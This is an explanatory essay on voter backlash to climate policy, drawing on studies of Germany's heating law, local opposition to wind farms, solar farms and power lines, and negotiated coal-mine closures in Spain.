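The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had agreed that from 2025 every new heating system should use at least 65% renewable energy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the coalition moved the date up to January 2024. On February 28, 2023, before the cabinet had approved a bill, newspapers reported on a leaked draft from the economics ministry, then led by Robert Habeck of the Greens, under headlines about a ban on gas and oil heating. The 65% rule applied only to newly installed systems, but it would take effect in ten months, and nobody could yet say which technologies would count or how much the government would contribute to the cost.

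The coalition kept changing the bill in public. In April the cabinet exempted homeowners over 80, and the final law dropped that exemption. In July the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the final vote because members of parliament had had too little time to study the text. (Three years later the court decided that there is no speed limit on hasty lawmaking, as Rath (2026) reported in *Urteil zum Heizungsgesetz*.)

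Parliament passed a much weaker version on September 8, 2023. The 65% rule would not apply to existing buildings until their area had a heating plan, due by mid-2026 in large cities and mid-2028 in smaller towns. More technologies counted as renewable, owners could keep repairing old boilers, and fossil heating could continue until 2045.

The government did not settle the new subsidies until December 29. They covered 30% of the cost for everyone and more for early buyers and people on low incomes, up to 70% of the first €30,000. On a €30,000 heat pump, a poor owner might therefore pay €9,000 and a rich one €21,000. This compensation was substantial, but Germans had argued about the law for ten months before they could know how much they would get.

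### The elections in Bavaria and Hesse

Bavaria and Hesse held state elections on October 8, 2023, a month after the law passed. Kistinger and colleagues studied whether the parties in the federal government lost more support in places that faced higher costs. Nobody has a record of what the law would have cost each household, so they estimated exposure from census data for 100-meter squares.

Each square's score is the share of homes that owners live in, multiplied by the share built before 1979 and the share with their own fossil heating. Shares of 50%, 60% and 80%, for example, give a score of 24%. A municipality's score is the average of its squares' scores, weighted by population. The median municipality scored 23%, a rough estimate of the share of households that the law could hit hard. The true share is probably higher, because old houses are more likely than new ones to burn gas or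 oil, and multiplying the shares ignores that. The score had little to do with average income, so it mostly measures horizontal inequality.

The heating law and the 2022 jump in energy prices both hit old, gas-heated houses, so comparing the change in votes between more and less exposed municipalities would not have separated their effects. Kistinger and colleagues therefore used Lower Saxony as a control, because it voted in October 2022, after energy prices had peaked but before the leak.

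Suppose the conservative vote share rose 5 percentage points more in exposed places than elsewhere in Bavaria and Hesse, and 2 points more in Lower Saxony. The 2 points would reflect energy prices and anything else that affected exposed places in all three states. The remaining 3 would be the estimated effect of the heating law. Economists call this a triple difference because it adds a comparison between states to an ordinary difference-in-differences.

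| Parties | Main estimate, in percentage points | With a separate trend for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives (CDU and CSU) | +6.5 | +1.5 |
| Far right (AfD) | +2.4 | About the same |
| Federal governing parties | −2.9 | Not statistically significant |

The main estimates compare a municipality with average exposure, which is 22% in Bavaria and Hesse, with a hypothetical one where the law would cost nobody anything. They don't measure statewide swings or the gap between the hardest-hit places and the rest. If one municipality has an exposure of 30% and another 20%, the expected difference between them is about 3 points for the conservatives, 1.1 for the AfD and 1.3 for the governing parties.

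The last column shows that the conservative gain falls by three quarters when the controls allow each state its own change between elections. Kistinger and colleagues treat the smaller figures as lower bounds because the stricter test probably also removes some of the law's effect. That is reasonable, but the size of the conservative gain remains very uncertain. The AfD's gain is the most reliable of the three results.

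The conservatives and the AfD together gained 8.9 points, but the federal governing parties lost only 2.9, so the other 6 came from elsewhere. Kistinger and colleagues trace the losses among other parties to the Free Voters, who governed Bavaria with the CSU. The Free Voters' leader, Hubert Aiwanger, had campaigned loudly against the heating law, so it is hard to see why people angry about the law would leave his party. Perhaps the estimate includes some local voters who moved between the two conservative parties for reasons that had little to do with heating. The comparison with Lower Saxony can't correct for that, because the Free Voters have little support there.

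The method also assumes that, without the law, the gap between exposed and less exposed places would have changed equally in all three states. Earlier elections look roughly consistent with this, but there is little history to check because the AfD was founded only in 2013 and did not run in Bavaria that year. Exposed places in Lower Saxony had already moved away from the governing parties in 2022. If similar voters in Bavaria and Hesse were already just as angry about energy prices, the study may understate the law's total effect. The study would also miss any anger that spread evenly through a state.

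Among the governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats lost support, while the Greens, who had championed the law, showed no measurable loss. The effects on the conservatives and the governing parties were larger in rural municipalities and in those that collected less tax, but did not vary significantly with residents' average income or unemployment.

### Who expected to pay

More people felt affected by the law than owned the kind of house it targeted. For *Not in My Basement* (2026), Bechtel, Blossey and Michel surveyed 2,377 people in December 2024 and January 2025. Half talked with an AI chatbot that asked follow-up questions, and the other half answered the main questions in writing. A language model then sorted the answers by whether they described any economic effect on the respondent's household.

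| Group | Own a home with fossil heating | Describe an economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 33% | 46% |
| CDU/CSU supporters | 43% | 46% |
| AfD supporters | 37% | 60% |
| Green supporters | 24% | 33% |

The two columns do not always cover the same people. Among owners with fossil heating, 58% described an effect, compared with 40% of everyone else. That 40% includes tenants, who may have been right, because landlords could add part of the cost of a new heater to the rent.

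Nearly 40% of those who felt affected gave rising heating costs as a reason, and only about 20% gave the cost of replacing a heater. But the law did not raise the price of gas in 2022. Many people seem to have conflated the law with the energy crisis and blamed the government for expensive heating, though some may have meant costs they expected later.

The AfD figures could mean that the party persuaded its supporters that the law would hurt them, or that people who felt hurt by the law switched to the party. Bechtel and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because few respondents reported changing parties. A single survey can't settle this, and the election results suggest that at least some voters did switch.

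Some respondents also objected to compulsion. Among owners with fossil heating, 22% complained, without prompting from the chatbot, that the government was intruding on their decisions. People who made this complaint rated the law at least one point lower on an 11-point scale than others with the same party and type of heating. That gap is larger than the one between people with fossil heating, who rated the law 4.6 on average, and everyone else, who rated it 5.3. About one in five respondents complained that the process was confusing, but that complaint had no clear link to support for the law.

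Bechtel and colleagues also tested whether a better law would have been popular. Each respondent rated one hypothetical heating law with a randomly chosen cost, deadline, subsidy for low-income households and sponsoring party. Raising the cost from €10,000 to €40,000 lowered support by 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the subsidy from 30% to 50% or 70% added 6 to 7 points, and an endorsement from the respondent's own party added 14.9.

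From these ratings they predicted that 34% of people would favor a law with a €10,000 cost, a 70% subsidy and a deadline of 2050. A law resembling the original proposal would get 20%, and the least attractive version 13%. Only a rating of 7 or more out of 11 counted as support, so the remaining 66% in the first case includes people who gave middling ratings. All three versions also named the Greens as sponsor. The experiment therefore shows that generous terms alone would probably not have won a majority, but it doesn't rule out a majority under other conditions.

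### Telling owners what the law says

Habeck admitted to communication failures, and many commentators thought that Germans disliked the law because they misunderstood it. In *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025) tested whether accurate information would increase support, using a sample of 2,668 homeowners and landlords in February and March 2024. One group read nothing about the law. A second read a balanced 161-word summary of the deadlines, fines, subsidies and rules for tenants. A third read only the strict parts, and a fourth read only the lenient parts.

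All participants then rated the law and took a quiz with 12 questions. Owners who had read nothing got 6.2 answers right on average, barely better than guessing. The full summary raised the score by about one answer. It had no detectable effect on how sensible people found the law (−0.04 on a five-point scale, with a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to +0.10). It also did not change their heating plans or how much of €100 they would give to a climate charity. A person's politics did predict support. Owners who ranked the environment as the top goal of government rated the law 0.87 points higher than other owners.

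The experiment rules out a large benefit from a short, balanced text. It is weaker evidence about knowledge in general, because one extra correct answer is a small improvement. The effects of balanced facts may also offset each other, since owners who knew about the fines liked the law less, while those who knew about the subsidies liked it slightly more. A general summary also couldn't include what a heat pump would cost in each owner's house, which was probably what owners most wanted to know.

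Bechtel and colleagues found a similar result when they gave people a single sentence to read about the law. People who read that it helps fight climate change supported it about as much as people who read that it burdens households. The five-minute video in the 20-country survey by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues worked better. This may be because the video explained more, or because Germans had already been arguing about this law for a year.

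Many owners seem to have objected to the law more than to the technology. Only about a third of owners who planned to install a new heating system within a year wanted a fossil one, even though most existing buildings did not yet have to meet the 65% rule. But many owners who had switched, or planned to, said they felt pressured into it, so the law may have both changed what people bought and annoyed them.

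### Milan, the Netherlands and four explanations

In 2019 Milan began banning older, more polluting cars from most of the city. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo, Margalit and Percoco, 2024) compares owners of banned cars with owners of similar cars that narrowly avoided the ban. The ban cost affected owners a median of €3,750, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely than the other owners to vote for the Lega, a radical-right party, in that year's European election. They had not turned against environmental protection in general. Affected owners who received compensation from the local government were no more likely than unaffected owners to switch to the Lega, which suggests that compensation can prevent a political backlash. However, the city did not distribute the money at random, so recipients may have differed in other ways.

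In *The Energy Transition and Support for the Radical Right*, Voeten (2025) found that after the Netherlands raised taxes on household gas, people more exposed to the higher costs moved further toward the radical right than those less exposed.

Material cost clearly matters, since the people or places with more to pay shifted more in all three countries. But it can't explain how widely Germans disliked the heating law. Support differed by only 0.7 points on an 11-point scale between people with and without fossil heating, and millions of people who did not have to replace anything still felt affected.

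Uncertainty may help explain why the worry spread. A driver in Milan could look up whether the city had banned his car, but a German homeowner in the spring of 2023 did not know whether the bill would be €20,000 or €53,000, or how large the subsidy would be. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters who are unsure how a reform will affect them oppose it if they expect to lose on average. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no government has introduced the same law with the subsidies settled first. The law also remained unpopular after a full year of subsidies, perhaps because opinions had already hardened or because people doubted, correctly, that it would last.

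Partisanship had the largest effect in the experiment with hypothetical laws, more than twice that of a bigger subsidy. This explains why people with the same heater disagreed, but not why this law was so useful for the opposition to attack when many other climate measures were not. A likely reason seems to be that people faced a large, uncertain bill for something in their own basements.

People's dislike of being forced to replace their heating is hard to separate from their concern about cost. One AfD supporter told the interviewer that "if the government wants this, they should also cover all the costs," a complaint about both. It seems likely that cost and uncertainty started the backlash, and that party politics and resentment of the mandate spread it to people who had little to lose. If so, settling the subsidies before announcing the rule would have helped, though probably not enough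 to make the law popular.

### The law that replaced it

The CDU and CSU had passed the original heating law of 2020 while in government, but they campaigned in 2025 to repeal the 2023 version. On July 10, 2026, the Bundestag replaced it by 322 votes to 272, according to taz's *Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz* (2026). The Social Democrats, who had helped pass the 65% rule, backed its removal as the conservatives' coalition partner. The AfD, the Greens and the Left had said they would vote against the new law.

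The amending law, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gebäudeenergiegesetzes* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), lists ten options for an owner who replaces a heating system, including gas and oil boilers, heat pumps, district heating and combinations of these. A gas or oil boiler installed after July 29, 2026, must produce a rising share of its heat from biomethane, bio-oil, hydrogen or similar fuels. The last column of the table shows how much this would add to the yearly bill of the old 130-square-meter house if these fuels cost twice as much as natural gas, an illustrative assumption.

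| From January | Minimum share of low-carbon fuel | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | €200 |
| 2030 | 15% | €300 |
| 2035 | 30% | €590 |
| 2040 | 60% | €1,190 |

Owners can meet the early steps in other ways, for example with solar heating panels. Boilers that were already in place are exempt. A further law is supposed to make suppliers sell only climate-neutral heating fuel from 2045, which would also affect old boilers.

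The law gives tenants some protection. Landlords who install a new fossil boiler must pay half of its carbon costs and gas network charges from 2028, according to the economics ministry's summary, *Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz beschlossen* (BMWE, 2026). From 2029 they must also pay half of the extra cost of the low-carbon fuel, but only for the first three steps, which exclude the increase to 60%.

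Supporters say the law restores owners' choice and keeps the climate targets in force. The ministry told parliament in June that the change to clean heating can succeed only with owners' support (Bundesregierung, 2026). It cited a survey in which almost 60% of private landlords planned no energy renovation, mainly because of unclear rules, a lack of guidance and high costs. That is a fair criticism of the 2023 law, but the conservatives had been promising to repeal it for more than a year, which must have added to the uncertainty.

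Environmental and business groups have made similar criticisms of the new law. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, argues in *Wir kritisieren die Streichung der 65 Prozent Regel* (2026) that dropping the 65 percent rule endangers the path to climate neutrality and makes planning harder for households and installers. BNW (2026), a business association, objects that the law sets no end date for new gas and oil boilers and encourages people to delay investing. Kirchner (2026) reports in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* that Deutsche Umwelthilfe and four young tenants have challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it allows fossil heating for decades and fails to protect tenants.

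Other opponents think the law still goes too far. Some argued in a Bundestag motion that ending the 65% rule was symbolic, because the obligation had merely moved from the heater to the fuel. This criticism has some merit, because the new law replaces a large upfront cost with a smaller one that grows over time and is easier to overlook when buying a boiler.

The fuel supply is also uncertain. ntv's *Reiche will Industrie und Gewerbe von Pflicht zur Grüngasquote befreien* (2026) reported doubts that there will be enough biogas, and said that economy minister Katherina Reiche planned to exempt industry and commerce from the quota on suppliers. Olson would have expected organized businesses to get an exemption before households did. Environmental and consumer groups called the reliance on biofuels expensive and misguided (Krüger, 2026, *Kritik an Reiches Heizungsplänen*). The quota was still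 only planned in early December, and *Geplante Biogasquote* (Koch, 2026) reported that an analysis by the Bundestag's research service found private households would pay considerably more.

A boiler bought in 2027 could easily still be running in 2040, when the 60% step takes effect. If many people buy one, they will share a reason to ask parliament to lower that step, and they will be easier to organize than the scattered homeowners of 2023 because the cost will appear on every bill. The law's climate benefit therefore depends on a credible promise to impose a cost fourteen years from now, but Germany replaced its last heating law in less than three years.

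## Local opposition to wind farms, solar farms and power lines

The household that buys a heat pump pays for it, but a wind farm also burdens neighbors who did not choose it. They may hear the blades, lose a view and get less for their house, while everyone on Earth shares the climate benefit. Most people in a village may therefore oppose a nearby wind farm even when most of the country supports wind power.

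People who object to a local wind farm may support wind power as much as the rest of the country does. Suppose a wind farm would lower the price of a nearby £250,000 house by 8%. The owner loses £20,000 if the developer builds on the next hill and nothing if it builds forty miles away, while the climate benefits about equally either way. She can sincerely tell a pollster that she supports wind power and then write to the council to object. Critics call such objectors NIMBYs, for "not in my backyard," although some oppose turbines anywhere.

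Many objections are about the process rather than the turbines. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons for opposing energy projects from earlier research. Some are harms, such as spoiled views, noise, lost farmland, damage to wildlife and lower property values. Others are grievances: residents heard about the project only after the decision, nobody local owns any of it, or they distrust the developer and the regulator. Addressing the harms doesn't resolve the grievances, or vice versa. For example, moving a turbine a kilometer away makes it quieter but doesn't satisfy residents who think the council had already made up its mind.

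### Ontario takes the decision away from the neighbors

In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered developers a fixed, profitable price for renewable electricity and took away municipalities' power to refuse a project. Premier Dalton McGuinty later said that leaving decisions to local authorities would have "driven a stake through the heart" of the program. By 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500 megawatts of wind power. More than 50 groups formed to fight the turbines, and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions against them.

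The law also created something close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign people to groups almost at random. Comparing towns with and without turbines is usually misleading, because developers avoid towns where residents oppose them. In Ontario, those towns couldn't refuse turbines, so developers built where the wind was strong and a landowner would sign a lease.

In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, the political scientist Leah Stokes (2015) measured how much support the Liberals lost because of the turbines. She followed 6,186 voting precincts, with about 350 voters each, through the provincial elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011, mainly using a difference-in-differences design. The Liberals' vote share fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in those without one, and by 8 to 10 points more where a turbine was already running.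 She could detect losses up to 3 kilometers from the turbines, but not at 4 or 5.

As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, since wind should affect votes only by attracting such proposals. This method gave an estimated loss of about 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposal. Voters also seem to have blamed the government responsible for the law, since the federal Liberals, who had no say over it, lost only 1 or 2 points in the same areas.

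These effects are large, but they fall on few people. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. Angry voters within 3 kilometers of a turbine were too few to have much effect on that support or on the election. Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of the turbines, an average of 233 in each of the 26 districts she studied, and thinks the turbines may not have decided a single seat. But the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines. Politicians believed that opponents had swung the election, so the government stopped approving new turbines.

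The same government was also closing Ontario's coal plants, and that policy stayed popular. According to the Smart Prosperity Institute (2020), people in the south of the province could see that there were fewer smog days.

### Italian voters who rewarded wind farms

Ontario's backlash isn't a general rule. In *Is local opposition taking the wind out of the energy transition?*, Daniele, de Blasio and Pasquini (2024) studied regional elections in southern Italy between 2000 and 2019. Regional governments there must approve every wind farm, so voters know whom to hold responsible. Like Stokes, the economists used wind speed to predict where turbines would go.

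Center-left regional governments did about 8.6 percentage points better in municipalities that had gained a turbine during their term. Center-right governments did 0.7 points worse, which is not statistically significant. This is probably because left-wing voters want wind farms and reward a government that delivers them. Daniele and colleagues also cite a study of Minnesota in which incumbents gained 2.5 points for each additional turbine.

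The size of the Italian gain is doubtful, though. A simpler comparison that leaves out wind speed gives a gain of only about 1.5 points. When the economists measured turbine capacity instead of whether a municipality had gained a turbine, center-right governments did lose votes.

Election results can also miss opposition that succeeds, because if a town is angry enough to keep turbines out, no government loses votes over them. The municipalities that never got a turbine had more expensive houses and more tourist accommodation, even after accounting for wind speed, as one would expect if opponents were succeeding there. Daniele and colleagues tested this indirectly by repeating the analysis on municipalities that resembled the ones without turbines. They again found no significant backlash, but the gain for the left shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer significant either. The margins of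 error in this smaller sample were wide enough to include a backlash larger than Ontario's. Their draft's conclusion that local opposition isn't holding back Italian wind power seems too strong, because they showed only that building turbines hadn't clearly lost governments votes, and opponents may still have stopped some turbines from being built.

### What British refusals cost

The British government keeps a database of every sizable wind and solar project proposed since 1990, including the failures, so researchers can study the projects that opponents stopped. Stephen Jarvis used it to study about 4,000 projects in *The Economic Costs of NIMBYism*. Planners approved 73% of solar projects at the first decision but only 41% of wind projects, and a decision on wind took about a year and a half.

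Jarvis first estimated each project's costs and benefits. The benefits were the value of the electricity and of the carbon dioxide and air pollution avoided. The costs were those of building and running the project, plus the loss to its neighbors, which he measured by comparing house prices near completed projects with prices near projects that developers had proposed but never built. A wind farm of more than 10 megawatts lowered the price of homes within sight of it and up to 4 kilometers away by 8 to 10%. He found no clear loss near solar farms.

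He then checked which of these amounts planners responded to. In wealthier areas, an extra £10 million of losses to nearby homes lowered a wind project's chance of approval by 2.4 percentage points. In poorer areas, the same loss made no significant difference. Local councils were not clearly more likely to approve more valuable projects in any area, which makes sense because a council answers only to the people who bear the local losses. It has reason to reject a wind farm that would bring the country a net £40 million and cost its neighbors £10 million, even though the country would be £30 million ahead.

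Jarvis estimated the cost of these decisions by calculating how much better the country could have done if it had chosen differently among the projects developers proposed.

| Projects built | Lifetime electricity | Net benefit to society | Improvement, as a share of actual project costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual ones | 2,904 TWh | £9.3 billion | – |
| The best in each council area, year by year | Same | £15.4 billion | 4% |
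| The best in each council area, in any year | Same | £35.2 billion | 18% |
| The best anywhere, year by year | Same | £46.8 billion | 26% |
| Every project worth building | 4,509 TWh | £64.1 billion | – |

In the last row, Britain gets 55% more wind and solar electricity than it actually did. Planners had refused most of the worthwhile projects that were never built.

Local opposition doesn't account for all of these figures. Wind and solar equipment became much cheaper over the period, so some of the 18% probably comes from building later rather than choosing projects better. The 26% includes the cost of hundreds of councils not coordinating. Jarvis also judged old decisions using prices and forecasts that planners didn't have. On the other hand, his figures leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

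Jarvis estimates that neighbors' losses from all the projects that were built total £8.5 billion, far less than the £160 billion in benefits.

### Local bans in the United States

American counties and towns often have the power to restrict renewable energy projects, which Ontario took from its municipalities. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, counted 888 restrictions on renewable energy by the end of 2025, 23 at the state level and the rest local. That is well above the previous year's count, partly because the researchers got better at finding older restrictions. They also counted 567 projects that had met serious organized opposition. About 40% of those projects are no longer going ahead, though not always because of the opposition. Planetizen's *Idaho county overturns clean energy ban, may get state’s largest solar-and-storage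 facility* (2026) reports that nearly 25% of counties have a ban or restriction.

Most projects that get built face little conflict. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts studied 686 large solar farms that opened in 2022 and 2023 and found little or no conflict over 56% of them and a lot over 19% (UMass Amherst, 2026). The sample understates conflict because it excludes solar farms that opponents stopped. Neither this sample nor a list of contested projects, which omits uncontested ones, can be used to calculate the share of proposals that fail because of local opposition.

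A renewable energy group alleges that a single activist may be behind a surge of local solar restrictions across New York State, according to Heatmap's *Why New York State Suddenly Has So Many Solar Restrictions* (2026). Heatmap's *The Rise of 'None-of-the-Above' Local Energy Laws* (2026) reports that some counties now restrict solar farms, batteries and data centers together.

Restrictions can also be lifted. The Idaho county banned renewable energy outright in 2024, was reconsidering by September 2026 (KLCC, *This rural county banned renewables. Now it's having second thoughts*, 2026), and has now lifted the ban. *Researchers expect 'biggest year yet' for energy siting bills in 2027* (Koons, 2026) reports that 43% of more than 200 state bills on siting renewable energy in 2026 were restrictive, but only two of those had become law by late August. A researcher who tracks the bills suspected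 that many legislators had introduced them mainly to please constituents.

### A power line through Maine

A power line can be harder to site than a wind farm, because it needs permission along its whole length and may deliver nothing to the places it crosses. In January 2018, Massachusetts chose a line through New Hampshire, called Northern Pass, to bring in hydropower from Quebec. New Hampshire's siting committee rejected the line a week later. Massachusetts then turned to the New England Clean Energy Connect, a 145-mile line through Maine that would carry 1,200 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

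Massachusetts electricity customers would pay for the power line and get most of the power, while Maine would get a 53-mile clearing through its western forest and about $250 million in benefits over 40 years. Opponents feared the line would harm the forest and the tourism that depends on it, doubted that the hydropower would lower emissions, and disliked the utility building the line. Companies that owned gas and nuclear plants in New England stood to lose sales and paid for much of the campaign against it.

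In November 2021, 59% of Maine voters backed a law to block the line, although construction had already begun. The developer stopped work and sued. In April 2023, a jury decided that the company had built enough in good faith to have a right to finish. The line began commercial service in January 2026, about three years late, and its estimated cost had risen from $950 million to about $1.5 billion.

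### Washington against offshore wind

The federal campaign against offshore wind has little to do with local opposition. The federal government controls the seabed more than a few miles from shore, so it can stop a wind farm that the nearest state wants. Some fishing crews and coastal towns oppose the turbines, but several coastal states went to court to defend the projects.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump halted new federal approvals for wind power. In August his administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and in December it suspended five projects under construction, citing national security. Judges let the work resume, and some suggested that the government was not making the argument in good faith, according to Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*. A court had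 also struck down the halt on approvals, and the administration dropped its appeal in June 2026 (Farah and Clark 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*).

The administration has had more success by paying developers to abandon their projects. By July 2026 it had spent $2.7 billion to end nine planned wind farms, according to *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects* (Patteson, 2026). Invenergy agreed to give up four leases for $765 million and to invest in American oil and gas (Law360, *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*). In August a court allowed the government to reconsider permits it had granted to Atlantic Shores, a wind project off New Jersey (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*).

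Court victories haven't led to many new onshore wind farms either. By late October, the Trump administration had approved only upgrades to existing wind projects, according to Heatmap's *Trump Hasn’t Been Advancing New Wind Farms During Permitting Talks* (2026).

### Do opponents just not understand?

Verma and colleagues argue that opposition to energy projects rarely comes from a lack of understanding, and that public education campaigns that assume it does will probably fail. They were writing for developers of fusion power, who hope to avoid the opposition that nuclear fission met. Developers often assume that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it and will accept it once somebody explains it, an assumption scholars call the deficit model.

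The Sabin Center, the Columbia University group that counted the American restrictions, by contrast sees misinformation as a frequent cause of local opposition. Its *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy* accompanied a report rebutting 38 false claims about clean energy, although the group accepts that projects have real drawbacks.

The deficit model, which attributes opposition to a lack of information, does a poor job of explaining opposition to wind farms. Neighbors who expect turbines to lower the value of their houses are often right. In Ontario, the Liberals lost more votes where turbines were already running than where developers had only proposed them, even though people living near running turbines had direct experience of them. The model explains some other complaints better. Many rural Ontarians said that turbines gave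 them headaches and other illnesses, which peer-reviewed studies did not support. Someone who expects a solar farm to lower the value of a house by a tenth is probably mistaken, since the few studies of solar farms have found small losses or none.

Even when an objection rests on a mistake, correcting it may not change the person's mind, just as an accurate summary didn't make Germany's heating law more popular. People may cite a health risk because it sounds more serious at a hearing than a spoiled view. Verma and colleagues' list doesn't show how often this happens, because it records objectors' complaints but not whether they are right or which complaint matters most to them. They were also arguing for public participation, not conducting a systematic review. Their "rarely" is probably too strong, but they are right that a leaflet won't answer most objections.

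### Payments, shares and an early say

Developers can compensate neighbors who lose money. Jarvis simulated simple schemes that pay households according to their distance from the turbines, the size of the project and local house prices. Most payments were a few hundred pounds, though a small number reached several thousand. The payments would cover most households' losses and cost the developer an average of about £6,500 a year per megawatt, or about £2 per megawatt-hour for a typical British wind farm.

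Some Scottish wind farms already pay £2,000 to £4,000 per megawatt a year into community funds, but nearly all of that goes to local organizations and very little directly to the households with the worst view. The simulation can't show whether people would stop objecting if they got the money, but Jarvis cites studies from Germany and the United States in which extra local tax revenue made wind and solar projects more attractive. British councils have historically not received such revenue because the relevant taxes went to the central government.

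Offering money can also backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for storing nuclear waste. About 51% said they would accept the facility. When told that the government would also pay every resident thousands of francs a year, only 25% accepted. People who had been willing to do a civic duty apparently didn't want to look as if they had been bought. The effect may be weaker for wind farms, because nuclear waste frightens people more than turbines do, but a developer who offers money before anyone has discussed the site is taking a risk. Maine's $250 million package didn't win over its voters either.

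Shared ownership might avoid looking like a bribe, because residents own part of the project instead of being paid to tolerate it. The best-known comparison comes from southwest Scotland, where residents of the island of Gigha own their turbines through a community trust. A 2010 study found them consistently more positive about wind power than people on nearby Kintyre, where companies own the wind farms, though most people in both places liked wind power. Gigha's residents had also bought their whole island a few years earlier, so they may already have been unusually keen on joint projects.

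The evidence on early consultation is weaker. Surveys often find that people who felt involved are happier with the result, but people who like a wind farm may also remember the planning process more favourably. Residents interviewed in Puglia, in southern Italy, complained that developers and authorities had hardly involved them and had not been open about how they chose the sites. Verma and colleagues want fusion developers to start consulting people much earlier, while engineers can still change the plant, using focus groups, design workshops and virtual-reality models. No commercial fusion plant is running yet, so nobody knows whether this will reduce opposition.

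It is also unclear who should make the final decision. The Massachusetts researchers found less conflict over solar farms where the state issued the permits, but their lead author, Juniper Katz, warned against concluding that state permitting is better. Ontario's experience with wind turbines is a good reason for caution. In 2015, Britain instead required developers of onshore wind farms to win much broader local agreement. In England and Wales, this was close to a consensus voting rule, and developers largely stopped applying. Jarvis calculates that they would have proposed another 5.6 gigawatts by 2022 if they had continued at the earlier rate.

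## Coal closures in Spain and South Africa

When cleaner sources replace coal, people downwind breathe cleaner air and the world warms slightly less, but coal towns lose jobs in mines and power stations. Spain's government agreed on terms with the miners' unions in 2018, before the mines closed. South Africa's state-owned electricity company, Eskom, closed the Komati power station in 2022, when most of the replacement work was still to come.

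### What a town loses besides wages

When a mine or power station closes, local businesses such as barbers and garages lose customers. Suppose a power station pays residents €10 million a year, and 30% of what residents earn becomes income for other residents. The closure then costs local businesses and their staff €3 million a year, they in turn spend €0.9 million less with one another, and so on. Including the original €10 million, the town loses about €14.3 million a year. The council also collects less tax as more people need its help. Before Komati closed, local and provincial officials raised concerns about livelihoods, businesses, the tax base and crime, according to the Presidential Climate Commission's *Early Lessons and Recommendations from Komati’s Decommissioning and Repurposing Project* (2023).

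House prices can fall after a closure because many owners want to leave at once and few people want to move in. A worker who owns a house may therefore lose a salary and much of the family's savings at the same time. Eskom had sold the 640 houses it once owned in Komati village, so residents rather than the company would bear any fall in prices.

A pension also can't replace the identity people get from the industry. One worker told the commission that he was "born into coal, lived coal." *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) cites surveys from the United States and India in which people in coal regions preferred spending that helps the whole community over money for the affected workers alone.

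### Spain negotiates before closing its mines

Spanish coal mining employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-twentieth century but fewer than 1,700 by 2017, according to the appendix to the study by Bolet and colleagues. The mines depended on subsidies, and a 2010 European Union decision required uncompetitive mines that received state aid to close by the end of 2018. Many people in the mining regions still hoped that Spain could renegotiate the deadline.

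Pedro Sánchez's Socialist Party took office in June 2018. His minister for the ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, negotiated for six weeks with mining companies, unions and provincial governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, and the government committed €250 million to the mining areas through 2027. The deal covered an estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors, so the funding came to about €149,000 per job lost, although that includes investment in the towns.

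Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for every year of service, and retraining for green industries. Someone with ten years in the mines would receive €10,000 plus almost a year's pay. The municipalities would get money for new businesses and for restoring land damaged by mining.

Union and company negotiators told Bolet and colleagues that they had wanted the mines to close later but respected Ribera for being open about the date. They said the payments to miners and the industrial projects for the towns were both important in winning their support.

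### The 2019 election in the mining towns

The agreement became law in January 2019, and Spain held a general election on April 28. Bolet and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel. The Socialists gained votes in both groups, but their share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 3.1 points. The gap between the two groups was fairly steady in the four previous elections, so the comparison looks sound.

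In a town where 2,500 people vote, 1.8 points is 45 votes. The gain is small, but a party closing the main local industry might have expected to lose votes. Another study found that governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved jobs abroad. If the Socialists would have lost as much by closing the mines without an agreement, a rough guess at the agreement's total effect is about 3.4 points.

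Bolet and colleagues found that the gain was no larger in municipalities where more residents were miners, which suggests that the payments to individual miners were not the main cause. The gain was 1.6 to 1.8 points larger in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. The unions had held local assemblies to explain the deal, and coal union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote.

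The union explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing Asturias with two other provinces, which may differ from it in other ways. The endorsement also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the agreement and how much from the unions' campaigning.

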